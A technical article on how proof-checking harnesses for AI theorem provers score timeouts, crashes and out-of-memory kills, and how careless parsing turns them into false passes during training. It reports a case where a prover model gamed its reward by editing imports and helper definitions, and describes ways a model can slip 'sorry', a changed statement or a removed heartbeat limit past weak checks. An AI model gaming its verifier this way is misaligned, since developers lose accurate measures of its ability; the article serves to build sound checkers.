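# Timeouts, crashes and resource exhaustion counted as successful proofs

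## How a submitted proof becomes a reward

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. It checks the proofs mechanically, so it can sort thousands of attempts into valid and invalid without a mathematician reading any of them. Developers of AI theorem provers, which are language models and search systems that try to write formal proofs on their own, use the results to test provers on benchmarks and to train them.

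A harness, the software around the proof assistant, submits candidate proofs, reads the replies and assigns scores. Sometimes no reply arrives because the check ran out of time or memory, the checker crashed, or the operating system killed it. The harness must still record a result, and a carelessly written one counts the absence of errors as a successful proof. Following one small theorem through every program that handles it shows where this can happen.

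### From the model's text to a Lean file

The theorem, adapted from an example in Harmonic's *Running Lean at Scale*, an engineering account by a company that trains models to prove theorems in Lean, is that an integer equal to 2 or −2 has square 4:

```lean
theorem sq_eq_four (n : ℤ) (h : n = 2 ∨ n = -2) : n * n = 4 := by
  rcases h with rfl | rfl <;> norm_num
```

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. The proof consists of tactics, commands that each transform the goals still to prove. Here `rcases` splits the hypothesis into two cases, replacing `n` with 2 in one and −2 in the other, and `norm_num` does the arithmetic in each.

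A model rarely submits such a tidy file. Its output often has paragraphs of reasoning around a block of code, and the harness has to extract the code. This step sometimes fails. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) logged 24,576 attempts from the training of a prover, of which 217 contained no Lean code that the harness could extract.

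The harness then assembles a complete file, which needs the right imports (usually Mathlib, the large community library of Lean mathematics) and the statement that the model was supposed to prove. A harness can keep its own copy of the statement and attach only the model's proof, or it can let the model write the whole file and compare the statements afterwards, as Milikic and colleagues do. Before running Lean, their harness rejects any candidate that exceeds 262,144 characters, declares no theorem, has the wrong imports or contains a forbidden construct such as `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof in both Lean and Isabelle. Lean accepts `sorry` because people often use it while a proof is under construction, but a harness should reject it.

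### What Lean does with the file

The harness sends the assembled file to a worker, which is a running checker process. In most Lean harnesses the worker is a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a long-running process that accepts code piece by piece and returns messages and proof states. Starting a worker is slow because it must load Mathlib, so harnesses keep a pool of workers that share the incoming checks. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely copied design. The server splits each script into a header of imports and a body, then sends only the body to an idle worker that has already loaded the same header. For the theorem above, the server sends a short JSON request in which one field holds the Lean text and another holds the number of the environment where Mathlib is loaded.

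The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes what happens next inside the worker. The parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, which the elaborator translates into Lean's core type theory, a much simpler language. During this translation, the elaborator runs the tactics, including `rcases` and `norm_num`, and replaces them with a proof term, one long expression with every inference explicit. It also writes messages to a log, marking each as information, a warning or an error.

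The proof term goes to the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that checks finished proofs. The kernel checks that the term proves the statement under the rules of the type theory, and Lean adds the theorem to its environment only if this check passes. The more complex code that searches for proofs and builds terms is outside the kernel, so if a bug in `norm_num` produced a bad term, the kernel would reject it. Programmers have also written independent versions of the kernel in Rust and in Lean itself, so anyone can check one against another.

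This is good reason to trust the kernel, but according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, its acceptance means only that the statement, as Lean interpreted it, follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The kernel can therefore work correctly and still accept a submission that doesn't prove the intended theorem. If the model had written `sorry` in place of its second line, Lean would have filled the gap with an axiom, `sorryAx`, and the kernel would have accepted the theorem as a consequence of that axiom. If the model had changed the conclusion to `n * n = n * n`, the kernel would have accepted a correct proof of a useless theorem.

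Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) write in *AXLE* that "compilation is not verification", and their service offers a separate check for each. The plain check compiles the file and returns the messages. The strict check takes a second file with the requested statement and rejects a candidate that proves something else, contains `sorry`, or relies on any axiom beyond the three standard ones. It assumes that every declaration in the environment went through the kernel in the normal way. This makes it much faster than tools that replay the whole proof, but it offers less protection against a candidate that uses Lean's own programming features to cheat.

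*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward was unsound even though the Lean kernel was sound. The harness checked that the file passed Lean and that the definition of the target theorem had not changed, but the model could edit everything around that theorem, including imports and helper definitions. The pass rate rose sharply around training step 80. The developers found that the model was exploiting this freedom, repaired the reward and resumed from step 80. They then compared proofs of 1,024 training problems from the two versions of the model. The basic Lean check passed 1,003 of the cheating model's proofs and 715 of the repaired model's, so that check alone would rank the worse prover well above the better one.

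### From Lean's reply to a number

After the kernel accepts the theorem, the worker has to report the result. *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4*, the documentation of the standard Lean REPL, lists three things in a reply: a number for the new environment, any messages, and any uses of `sorry`. But the REPL's source code, by Morrison (2023), omits a list from the JSON when the list is empty. A clean proof has no errors and no gaps, so the whole reply can be as short as `{"env": 1}`.

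The other replies mostly add to this one. For a proof with `sorry`, the REPL also returns an environment number, along with the position of the gap and a message whose severity is only "warning". For a proof with a failing tactic, it returns an environment number and a message of severity "error", so an environment number alone doesn't show that a proof succeeded. Morrison defines a separate reply for failures of the REPL itself, with a single field named `message` (singular), but a dead worker returns no reply.

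The reply then passes through more software before it is scored. In the design of Dos Santos and colleagues, a server gathers the workers' results and returns messages, an environment identifier and an elapsed time for each script, and the client has to derive a status from them. Suppose the parser at the end of this chain looks in `messages` for an entry marked "error", treats a missing list as an empty one, and awards a pass if it finds nothing. That rule correctly handles the theorem above and the failing tactic, which are probably the only cases its programmer tried. But it also passes the proof with `sorry`. It passes the REPL's own failure reply, because that reply has no `messages` field, and any empty record that an intermediate layer substitutes when no reply arrives.

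The fault fits in one sentence: "no error was reported" is not the same as "a proof was established".

A stricter checker reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because its result still has to pass through similar software. The Lean developers recommend a tool named comparator for proofs that nobody has reviewed, and it can check a proof with several independently written kernels. The Lean Language Reference still lists the correctness of comparator's own "plumbing" among the assumptions that a user has to make.

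This chain can produce two kinds of wrong score. A false pass is a candidate scored as proved although no valid proof of the requested statement was established. A false rejection is a valid proof of that statement scored as a failure. The harness of Milikic and colleagues compares statements as Lean prints them, so it can produce a false rejection when the model only renames a variable in the statement.

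Whether a pass is false depends on what the check established, not on whether the proof is valid. Usage in machine learning differs slightly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. The difference matters when a check does not finish, because a harness that scores a timeout as a proof has given a false pass even if a longer check would have accepted the candidate. Longer checks did accept the candidate in more than half of the timeouts that Milikic and colleagues later resolved.

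### What the number does in training

A false pass inflates a benchmark score, and in training it also changes the model. The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model generates responses, a program checks each one, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded kind of response more likely. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models after their initial pretraining. For provers, the reward is often binary. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) give 1 to a proof that Lean verifies and 0 to everything else.

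Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and judges each against the others, using the group-relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage of attempt $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all $G$ attempts in the group. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and some variants leave out the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of those with a negative $A_i$.

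If a group of eight attempts at a hard problem contains no valid proof, correct scoring gives every attempt a reward of 0 and an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. If one of the checks crashes and the harness scores it as a proof, the mean reward becomes 1/8 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The crashed attempt then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each, though their mathematics is no worse. In general, a lone pass in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ (with the standard deviation taken over the group itself), so in the groups of 32 that Ren and colleagues use it would be about 5.6. A false pass therefore gets the largest advantage when the group contains no valid proof. Gupta and Joshi argue more broadly that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

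A false rejection, by contrast, trains the model away from a valid proof. If two of the eight attempts are valid and the harness wrongly rejects one, that proof gets −0.38 instead of about +1.73.

Lost replies matter because they are routine at the scale of current training. For a while during its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, Harmonic ran Lean on nearly 500,000 CPUs at once, and it lists network problems and timeouts among the things its service must routinely handle. Milikic and colleagues, an academic group with far less hardware, also encounter timeouts regularly. They train on 128 problems per step with eight attempts at each, so 64 Lean workers must check 1,024 candidate proofs before the model can update. In the 24,576 attempts they logged, 870 checks hit the 60-second limit, or about 36 per training step. A harness that scored a timeout as a proof would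 have given the model that many false passes per step, even with no flaw in Lean.

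## The ways a proof check can end without a verdict

An inconclusive check, one that ended without establishing whether the proof is valid, can leave anything from a detailed error message to nothing at all, depending mostly on which layer stopped it. Lean keeps running after it enforces one of its own limits, so it can report which one was reached. If the operating system kills the Lean process, only the program that started it can detect this, and that program may also be gone if the whole machine is lost.

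### Lean's heartbeat limit

Lean's main built-in limit, the option `maxHeartbeats`, restricts memory allocations rather than running time. It applies to each command, such as a theorem with its proof. One heartbeat is a thousand small allocations, according to a post by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive. The default is 200,000 heartbeats, or 200 million allocations, and a value of 0 removes the limit. Lean's internal counter uses units a thousand times smaller than the option's, and the documentation page *Heartbeats* warns users who read the counter directly to divide by 1,000. Type-class search, which Lean runs in the background to find, for example, that the integers form a ring, has a separate limit of 20,000 heartbeats.

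A command that exceeds the limit stops with an error. Robert (2025), in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases*, quotes a typical one: "(deterministic) timeout at `whnf`, maximum number of heartbeats (200000) has been reached". `whnf` is the routine that was running when Lean detected the excess. The message has severity "error", so even a simple harness rejects the candidate, but it must read the text to distinguish an inconclusive check from a failed tactic.

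The word "deterministic" refers to the main advantage of counting allocations, which is that a proof reaches the limit at the same point even when a busy machine takes longer to get there. Under a wall-clock limit, which measures elapsed time, a proof that passes at night can time out during a training run. The count is still not perfectly repeatable. Each thread has its own counter, according to Kyle Miller in the Zulip Chat Archive, so a total can be unreliable when Lean moves work to another thread. Lean's API documentation adds that when Lean reuses an earlier result, it restores the heartbeat count only approximately. A new version of Lean or Mathlib may also take different steps through the same proof.

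Heartbeats are a poor measure of memory use. A user asked de Moura whether 10 KB per heartbeat was a reasonable estimate, and he described two kinds of program for which it fails. A loop that allocates and frees small objects uses many heartbeats but little memory. A program that builds a few huge arrays uses few heartbeats and can exhaust the machine's memory long before it reaches the heartbeat limit.

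The limit also depends on the running code, because Lean increments the counter all the time but acts on it only when the code calls a function that compares it with the limit. Lean's own elaboration routines do this often. However, Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, notes in the Zulip Chat Archive that `CoreM`, the programming layer on which they run, is the only core layer that uses heartbeats. The limit therefore won't interrupt an ordinary compiled function that runs for an hour without returning to that layer.

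A model that controls the text before the theorem can change the heartbeat limit on its own proof. Lean's command for counting heartbeats, whose code Kim Morrison posted in the Zulip Chat Archive, runs the command it measures under `set_option maxHeartbeats 0 in`, and a model can remove the limit the same way. A looping proof then never produces Lean's timeout message, and something outside Lean has to stop it. Attempts to change the limit can also fail. Robert had set it to 1 million on the command line and to 1 billion in the file, but the error still reported 200,000. A harness should therefore log both the limit it set and the limit reported in the error message.

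A surrounding tactic can sometimes catch the exception, although it isn't supposed to. The tactic `try` runs another tactic and carries on if that one fails. Lean's developers decided that `try` should not catch heartbeat or recursion errors, because otherwise the course of a proof would depend on resource settings. But a GitHub bug report, filed against Lean 4.19.0-rc2, shows that `try simp` suppresses a recursion error, although `try repeat rw` does not. The simplifier `simp` catches the error and wraps it in a new one, which hides the tag that `try` uses to recognize resource errors. The report demonstrates this only for recursion errors, but `simp` wraps heartbeat errors too, since Robert's timeout message begins with "tactic 'simp' failed, nested error", and Lean's test for heartbeat errors looks for a tag in the same place.

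A swallowed limit can't make the kernel accept a bad proof. The candidate goes on to its next tactic, so the same file may pass under one limit and fail under another. Search tactics can also hide whether a limit was reached. The widely used tactic Aesop has a function that puts a heartbeat limit on part of its search, but Miller points out in the Zulip Chat Archive that the function does not report whether the limit caused a failure.

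Harness code written in Lean has the reverse problem, because it needs to catch the exception. Qian (2024), in *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0*, describes an evaluation that gave each of several thousand test cases 51,200 heartbeats and caught the timeouts in its main loop. After the upgrade, ordinary `try`/`catch` no longer caught them, so one slow case ended the whole run. Lean provides `tryCatchRuntimeEx` for catching such errors. Cancelling a check throws an interrupt exception, which ordinary `try`/`catch` also misses and which travels to the top of the command. Anyone who stops checks by cancelling them should test whether any error reaches the log.

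### Endings that take the process with them

Lean has a second internal limit, `maxRecDepth`, on how deeply its routines may call themselves. It defaults to 512, and exceeding it normally produces an ordinary error message. Some recursive code does not go through this counter, though, and can overflow the stack, the memory that the operating system reserves for nested calls. Lean then prints a short notice on its error stream and aborts, and a REPL that crashes this way sends no JSON reply. The operating system reports to the parent process that signal 6 ended its child, which a Unix shell shows as exit status 134. A harness that reads only the reply channel misses both the notice and the signal.

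A proof check that runs out of memory can end in an orderly way or abruptly, depending on who sets the memory cap. *Isabelle Pool Server* (Ren and Li, 2026) describes a service that keeps a pool of Isabelle sessions for AI provers. In its experiments, each prover process had a 9 GB cap. A process that reaches its cap fails with an out-of-memory error, which the service names in its reply. Lean has a `--memory` flag for the same purpose, but Dardjonova (2025), in *limiting memory used by Lean*, found that Lean 4.21 rejected it as an unknown option on every file. Gu (2025) reported the same error in *How to set max memory in Lean*, and another user in that thread had seen it in every version since 4.19. A harness that uses the flag on a version with this bug will reject every valid proof, so its builder should test the flag on the installed version first.

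If the checker has no working memory cap of its own, Linux kills it with signal 9 when it exceeds its memory allowance. No program can catch this signal, so the checker cannot write a last message. A shell shows exit status 137 and Python's process library shows −9. Neither number is enough to identify the cause, because a harness usually sends the same signal to kill a slow worker. Ren and Li therefore also read `oom_kill`, a counter that Linux keeps for each group of processes and increases when it kills a process in that group for lack of memory.

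A killed process may leave partial output. When Lean checks a file from the command line, it prints messages as it finishes each command. If an easy lemma is followed by a theorem that exhausts the available time or memory, the log can contain only a harmless message about the lemma, with no error because the process was killed before Lean could report one.

If the network connection drops or a cloud provider reclaims the machine, the client doesn't even receive an exit status. It gets a connection error or reaches its own timeout, and neither shows whether the check was still running, had failed or had just succeeded.

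A verifier crash can also be recorded as a compiler error. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested whether models repair proofs better when given Lean's error messages. For 2 of the 137 failed proofs they had stored for one model, the "compiler error" was a message about a verifier crash. In a longer experiment, one model's prompt included such a message from attempt 14 to attempt 64, as though it described a fault in the proof. Li and Li scored all these checks as failures, so no false pass resulted.

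### Other proof assistants and program verifiers

Isabelle can also reply before it has finished checking a proof, which Lean's REPL does not do. It checks documents asynchronously, so a client can submit a proof and ask about it while the commands are still running. A theory is "settled" when every command in it has finished or failed. Before then, an empty list of errors may only mean that Isabelle has not reached the faulty line. In the October 2026 version of PIDE MCP, a tool that connects AI agents to Isabelle, an edit returned as soon as Isabelle had accepted the text, and the agent had to keep asking for the current state. Later versions can wait before returning, up to a timeout.

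By default, Ren and Li's service waits to reply until the submission has settled or the call's time budget has run out. If the budget runs out, the service sets `timed_out` to true in the reply, names the command still running, and removes the submitted text from the theory. Ren and Li tested this with 100 proof steps designed to loop forever. Twelve failed at once, and the service stopped each of the other 88 at its 5-second budget and named the stuck command.

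In the same test, the prover still held a median of 7 GB of extra memory after one kind of 120-second loop, and removing the text did not free it. With a cap of 9 GB, the next candidate in that session could run out of memory because of what the earlier one left behind. How a check ends may therefore depend on what the worker ran before as well as on the proof.

A timeout also doesn't show what was wrong with a proof. In another test, Ren and Li took 197 valid library proofs and replaced the name of one fact in each with an undefined name. Most failed immediately, but 13 ran until their budget expired. A proof that times out may also have nothing wrong with it, as with many of the timeouts that Milikic and colleagues logged.

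In Rocq, a tactic that never finishes gives no error. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes this problem in Aria, a system in which a coding agent writes Rocq proofs and a harness checks them one step at a time. If a tactic runs for more than 300 seconds, the harness stops it and reports the stuck step and the goal that was open just before it. The harness can identify the stuck step because it sends steps to Rocq one at a time. The limit applies to each tactic rather than to the whole proof, so twenty tactics that each take just under 300 seconds can run for almost 100 minutes.

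Dafny and Verus verify ordinary programs (Verus is for Rust) by turning each program and its specification into logical obligations and passing these to an SMT solver, which automatically searches for a counterexample to each one. The answer `unsat` means that no counterexample exists, so the obligation holds, and `sat` means that the solver found one. The third answer, `unknown`, means that the solver stopped without settling the question, either because its methods could not decide the formula or because it ran out of time or resources. The resource limit counts the solver's operations, much as heartbeats count Lean's allocations. Verus reports an exceeded resource limit as an error on the function. Dafny's closing summary counts timeouts separately from errors, so a run can end with "0 errors" and one timeout, and a parser that reads only the error count would miss the timeout.

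Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models against Dafny and Nagini, a similar verifier for Python. They gave each Dafny check 30 seconds and each Nagini check 90, because Nagini is slower to start, and they limited the solver's memory separately. Their harness reads the diagnostic for each obligation and compares the result with the verifier's summary line. It ignores the exit status, which merges too many outcomes into one number. A program that does not compile produces no failed obligations, so a formula that scores the share of obligations without a failure would give it full marks. Ma and colleagues therefore set its score to 0 explicitly.

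### Ordering nested limits

A typical harness puts several limits on the same check. Lean has a heartbeat limit, the server has a wall-clock limit for each worker, and the client has a timeout for the server's response. The innermost limit should fire first because its message is the most specific. Each outer limit is a backup for the one inside it.

Suppose a candidate contains a looping `simp`, and on this machine Lean needs 40 seconds to use up its heartbeats. The server allows 60 seconds, but someone has set the client to wait only 30:

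- At 0 seconds the client sends the proof.
- At 30 seconds the client gives up, closes the connection and records "no response".
- At 40 seconds Lean stops the command and writes an error that names the heartbeat limit. The server forwards a well-formed reply to a connection that is already closed.

Every component worked as intended, but the record is the same as if the machine had failed. If the client waits 75 seconds instead, Lean's message arrives at 40 seconds. If the machine is then so busy that Lean needs 70 seconds to reach the same count, the server kills the worker at 60 and reports a timeout, which reaches the client with 15 seconds to spare. Lean's own message is lost, but the harness still receives the reason the check ended.

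For two neighboring limits, the outer one needs to satisfy

$$T_{\text{outer}} > t_{\text{wait}} + T_{\text{inner}} + t_{\text{stop}} + t_{\text{report}}$$

where $T_{\text{inner}}$ is the inner limit in seconds, $t_{\text{wait}}$ is any delay between the start of the outer clock and the start of the inner one, and the last two terms are the time that the inner layer needs to stop the check and deliver its report. Stopping is usually quick. In Ren and Li's tests, removing a looping step took at most 0.6 seconds in 95% of cases under nearly every setting, but the corresponding figure under one setting was 4.2 seconds.

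A proof check can time out before it starts. In the training setup of Milikic and colleagues, each worker has an average of 16 candidates to check per step, at up to 60 seconds each. If a worker checks 16 in order and the first 15 all time out, the last one waits 15 minutes. A client clock that started at submission would expire during that wait, and the harness would record a timeout for a proof that Lean never checked. Starting a worker can also be slow. Ren and Li measured 6 seconds to start one kind of Isabelle session on an idle machine, and a median of 156 seconds with 32 workers. It is simplest to start the clock only when a worker that has finished loading receives the proof.

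Heartbeats have no fixed length in seconds, so it is hard to predict whether a proof check will reach Lean's heartbeat limit or the wall-clock timeout first. Li and Li combine a limit of 400,000 heartbeats with a timeout of 120 seconds. A single command reaches the heartbeat limit first only if it uses more than about 3,300 heartbeats per second, and that rate varies with the machine, its load and the proof. The heartbeat count also restarts with each command, so a file with ten slow lemmas can time out even if no lemma exceeds the heartbeat limit. A builder has to measure these rates on the real hardware under full load. How long the limits should be is a separate question that depends on their effect on training.

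### Recording which ending occurred

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), an annual contest for automatic program verifiers, is a useful model for recording how a proof check ended. BenchExec, the program that runs the competing tools under time and memory limits, fills in a status field for every run. If the tool gave an answer, the field contains `true`, `false` or `unknown`. Otherwise it contains an entry such as `TIMEOUT`, `OUT OF MEMORY` or `ERROR`, so readers don't have to infer from a blank field how the run ended.

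The scoring makes far fewer distinctions than the log. A correct `true`, meaning that the program satisfies its specification, earns 2 points, and a correct `false` earns 1. A wrong `false` loses 16 points and a wrong `true` loses 32. An unknown result, a timeout, a crash and running out of memory all earn 0. Answering `true` is therefore better on average than giving no answer only if the tool has more than about a 94% (32/34) chance of being right.

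A proof harness can likewise keep a detailed status beside a simple score, provided that it collects each trace from a component that still has it:

| Ending | What it leaves | Who can still report it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat limit | Error message naming the limit, unless a tactic absorbs it | Lean |
| Recursion limit | Error message, unless a tactic absorbs it | Lean |
| Stack overflow | Notice on the error stream, signal 6, no reply | Parent process |
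| Wall-clock limit | Timeout record; partial output or none from the checker | The program that runs the clock |
| Memory cap inside the checker | Out-of-memory error | Checker or its server |
| Kill by the operating system | Signal 9, perhaps partial output, a higher `oom_kill` count | Parent process and operating system |
| Lost connection or reclaimed machine | Connection error or silence | Client |
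| Reply before the theory has settled | Partial results, possibly without errors | A service that tracks each command's status |
| Solver answers `unknown` or exhausts its resources | Unproved obligation, usually with a reason | Program verifier |

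## Running checkers so that crashes and kills stay visible

An exit status shows that a process died, but the process may have checked hundreds of proofs by then. How easily a harness can trace a crash to the proof that caused it depends on whether the proofs share a process or only the memory of one machine.

### Fresh, reused and sandboxed workers

The simplest design starts a new Lean process for every candidate proof. When the process ends, the operating system frees all of its memory, and the exit status applies to exactly one candidate. But every process has to load Mathlib again, which often takes longer than checking the proof.

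A reused REPL loads Mathlib only once. *Kimina Lean Server* runs one reused REPL per processor core, and on 64 cores this reuse cut the time for 9,419 proofs from 15 minutes 28 seconds to 7 minutes 56 seconds. The developers first removed every proof that contained `sorry` or failed to compile, so the benchmark measures speed but does not test the state of a worker after a bad candidate proof.

Xin and colleagues' service, AXLE, keeps Mathlib preloaded but runs each request in its own sandboxed process, so definitions, options and memory don't carry over between requests. The sandbox also blocks network access and file-system writes. Xin and colleagues compared the three designs on 5,000 proofs, run eight at a time on a machine with 8 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory. Each proof had a time limit of 150 seconds.

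| Design | Median latency | 90th percentile | Proofs per second | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Lean process per proof | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 1.03 | 4,873 s |
| Reused REPL (Kimina) | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2.13 | 2,351 s |
| Sandboxed process, Mathlib preloaded (AXLE) | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2.09 | 2,389 s |

All three gave the same result on every proof, with 4,708 passes, 287 failures and 5 timeouts. AXLE's isolation added 0.3 seconds to the median check but only 38 seconds, or 1.6%, to the whole run, which is a small overhead for a training harness. The identical results are weaker evidence that reusing workers is safe, because there were few runaway proofs that could make a reused worker go wrong. Only 0.1% of these proofs timed out, compared with about 3.5% of the attempts in the training run that Milikic and colleagues logged.

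A harness can also reuse workers for the search and run the final check in a separate process. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover whose agents send exploratory queries to a pool of preloaded REPLs. In that setup, loading the imports takes tens of seconds, while a query to a preloaded worker takes about 0.2 seconds. A finished proof then goes to comparator, which runs Lean on the file independently of the search. Harmonic's prover also writes each proof it finds into a self-contained file, runs Lean on the file and checks which axioms the proof uses, according to *Aristotle* (2025). The second run can catch a false pass from a damaged worker, but it can't recover a valid proof that a damaged worker rejected, because only apparent successes are rechecked.

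### How one proof makes another fail

The proof that is running when a worker dies is not always the one that caused the death. For example, an Isabelle prover can keep the memory used by a rewriting loop after the loop has stopped, because Poly/ML, the system on which Isabelle runs, doesn't return that memory to the operating system. Ren and Li measured a median of 1.2 GB left over after 30-second loops, and 7 GB after a single 120-second attempt. Loops in another proof method, `metis`, usually left 130 MB or less.

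In these tests the next library proof still ran at its normal speed, on a host with 128 GB. The leftover memory matters when the host is nearly full. Suppose a server has a 48 GB limit and its 27 sessions use 37.5 GB, as in another of Ren and Li's tests:

- Session A runs a two-minute rewriting loop. The harness records a timeout, and the session keeps 7 GB, which brings the total to 44.5 GB.
- Session A starts on an unrelated proof.
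- Session B begins to loop. When it has taken another 3.5 GB, the server reaches its limit.
- Linux kills a process, usually the one that uses the most memory. This is session A's prover, at about 8 GB.

The harness now detects signal 9 on the unrelated proof in session A, while the loop in session B keeps running. A fail-closed harness wrongly rejects that proof if it was valid, whereas a fail-open harness gives it a false pass. In the fail-open case, anyone who reads the proof to find the trigger will find nothing unusual.

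A Lean REPL can run short of memory even without a loop, because it keeps the environments from earlier checks so that later requests can refer to them. LeanInteract's *Lean Servers* documents a Python library that can restart the REPL to clear these environments. By default it does so when the whole machine's memory use passes 80%, so a heavy proof in one worker can trigger restarts in the others. After five consecutive restart attempts it raises a `MemoryError`, even if the waiting proof is small.

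A timeout can also affect the proofs queued behind it. The library's basic class kills the REPL after a timeout and doesn't restart it. If the harness sends another proof without restarting it, the library raises a `ChildProcessError` because no process is running. A harness that handles all exceptions alike would record the same outcome for the looping proof and every proof after it.

Killing the worker is still the right choice because the standard REPL's replies contain no request identifier. Suppose proof A times out, and the harness leaves the REPL running and sends it proof B. The next reply is the late answer to A. If A was valid, the harness records B as passing, and it then matches every later reply from that worker to the proof after the one it answers.

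A harness that reuses workers should therefore discard a worker after any timeout, crash or unreadable reply. The restarts add little time. Milikic and colleagues need about 420 seconds to score a training step on 64 workers, with about 36 timeouts per step. Those 36 restarts would add an average of about 3 seconds per worker to each step if a restart takes 5 seconds, or about 17 seconds if it takes 30. Ren and Li's pool does not replace a session that has kept too much memory, so the client has to close it.

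Separate processes contain a crash much better than they contain memory use. When Ren and Li killed one of eight provers, the other seven kept answering, and the eighth session returned an error indicating that its prover had died. However, a single Java process coordinates all the sessions in their service, and if it crashes, every session is lost.

### Admitting work by memory

A memory cap on each worker protects the machine only if the caps together fit in its memory. Ren and Li's provers were each capped at 9 GB, so 27 of them could in principle use 243 GB on a server limited to 48 GB. The server's own processes need about 4 GB, so ruling this out would mean admitting only four sessions. Instead, the server admits or refuses each new session based on current memory use, on the assumption that most sessions stay small.

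Before starting a session, the server adds an estimate of the memory it will need to the memory already in use. If the sum exceeds 85% of the limit, the server closes idle sessions, and if that does not free enough memory, it refuses the request. Ren and Li tested this under the 48 GB limit by adding sessions one at a time. The server admitted 27 sessions. The next, estimated at 4 GB, would have raised the total from 37.5 to 41.5 GB, above the 40.8 GB threshold, so the server refused it with HTTP status 503. The reply included the memory in use, the memory available, a note that no session was idle, and an instruction to try again in 5 seconds. Linux killed no process during the test. After the client released half of its sessions, the next one was ready in 8.4 seconds.

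A refusal is easier to handle than a kill because it comes before any check has started. The harness can leave the candidate in its queue and record no outcome for the proof. Refusing sessions this way leaves memory unused, since Ren and Li estimate that 48 GB would hold about 35 sessions of the size they measured. The server applies this test only when a session starts, so it can't stop an admitted session from growing, as session A did in the example above. A pool still needs a memory cap on each worker and a rule for replacing workers that have grown.

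Limiting the number of simultaneous checks also helps. When Xin and colleagues sent AXLE 16 requests at a time instead of 8, on the same 8 processors, throughput stayed at 2.09 proofs per second while the median latency rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds. The added latency moved checks closer to their time limit. Extra requests can also use up memory. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on keeping large services running, describes how memory pressure in Java programs slows requests, so more of them are in progress at once and they use still more memory. Ganguly and colleagues cap expensive Lean queries at 16 per harness process.

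### Retrying lost checks

Harmonic runs Lean on preemptible machines, which are cheap because the cloud provider can take them back at any time. An early version of its service tied each client connection to one machine, so a client that lost its connection could not easily resume. In the current version each request carries the proof state it needs, and any machine can take it over:

1. The client sends a request with an identifier to a router and waits for the reply.
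2. The router forwards the request to a machine with an idle processor. If there is none, it puts the request in a queue that all clients share.
3. The machine disappears and its connection to the router closes. The router does not need to know whether the machine crashed or someone shut it down.
4. The router sends that machine's unfinished requests to other machines.
5. A reply arrives with the original identifier, and the client matches it to the waiting request.

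AXLE is more selective about what it retries. According to Axiom Math's *Python API Reference*, the service retries a check on several machines if a worker crashes, and reports an error only if they all fail. It never retries a check that reached its time limit or memory cap, on the grounds that the same input will give the same outcome. Axiom Math's *Tool Troubleshooting* lists separate error types for reaching the time limit, reaching the memory cap, and a crash that persists after the retries. By default, each request gets 120 seconds and 16 GB of memory.

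Assuming the same outcome is reasonable for a proof that loops, but a busy machine can push a slow proof past a wall-clock limit. In the overloaded run with 16 requests, AXLE's 90th-percentile latency nearly doubled, from 5.99 to 11.4 seconds. The numbers of passes, failures and timeouts did not change, so proofs that close to the limit were probably rare in this collection.

Retries are very effective against accidental losses. If 1% of checks fail for reasons unrelated to the proof, a training step with 1,024 candidates loses about ten results. Allowing up to three independent attempts per candidate reduces the loss to about one result per thousand steps.

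Retries are useless for a proof that crashes every worker that runs it, and each attempt takes down another worker. If the proof exhausts a whole machine's memory, it can also interrupt every other check on that machine. Retries at different layers multiply. If the service tries three workers per request and the harness makes three requests, one proof can crash nine workers. Axiom Math tells its users that retrying rarely helps once its own retries have failed.

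Repeated crashes do help to identify such a proof. Let $q$ be the share of candidates that always crash a worker, and $p$ the chance that any other check is lost by accident. After $k$ crashes in $k$ attempts, the probability that the candidate is responsible is

$$P = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)\,p^k}$$

With $q = 0.001$ and $p = 0.01$, this is about 9% after one crash, 91% after two and 99.9% after three. Two or three attempts are therefore enough, and the harness should then record a crash and stop. The calculation assumes accidental losses are independent, so each retry should run on a different machine, and the last should preferably use a fresh process with plenty of free memory.

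Retries can also hide crashes from the people training the model. When AXLE's second attempt succeeds, the client receives an ordinary reply with no sign that the first attempt crashed. The client can therefore miss a proof that crashes only sometimes, perhaps because it needs nearly all of a worker's memory, although a proof that always crashes still produces an error in the end.

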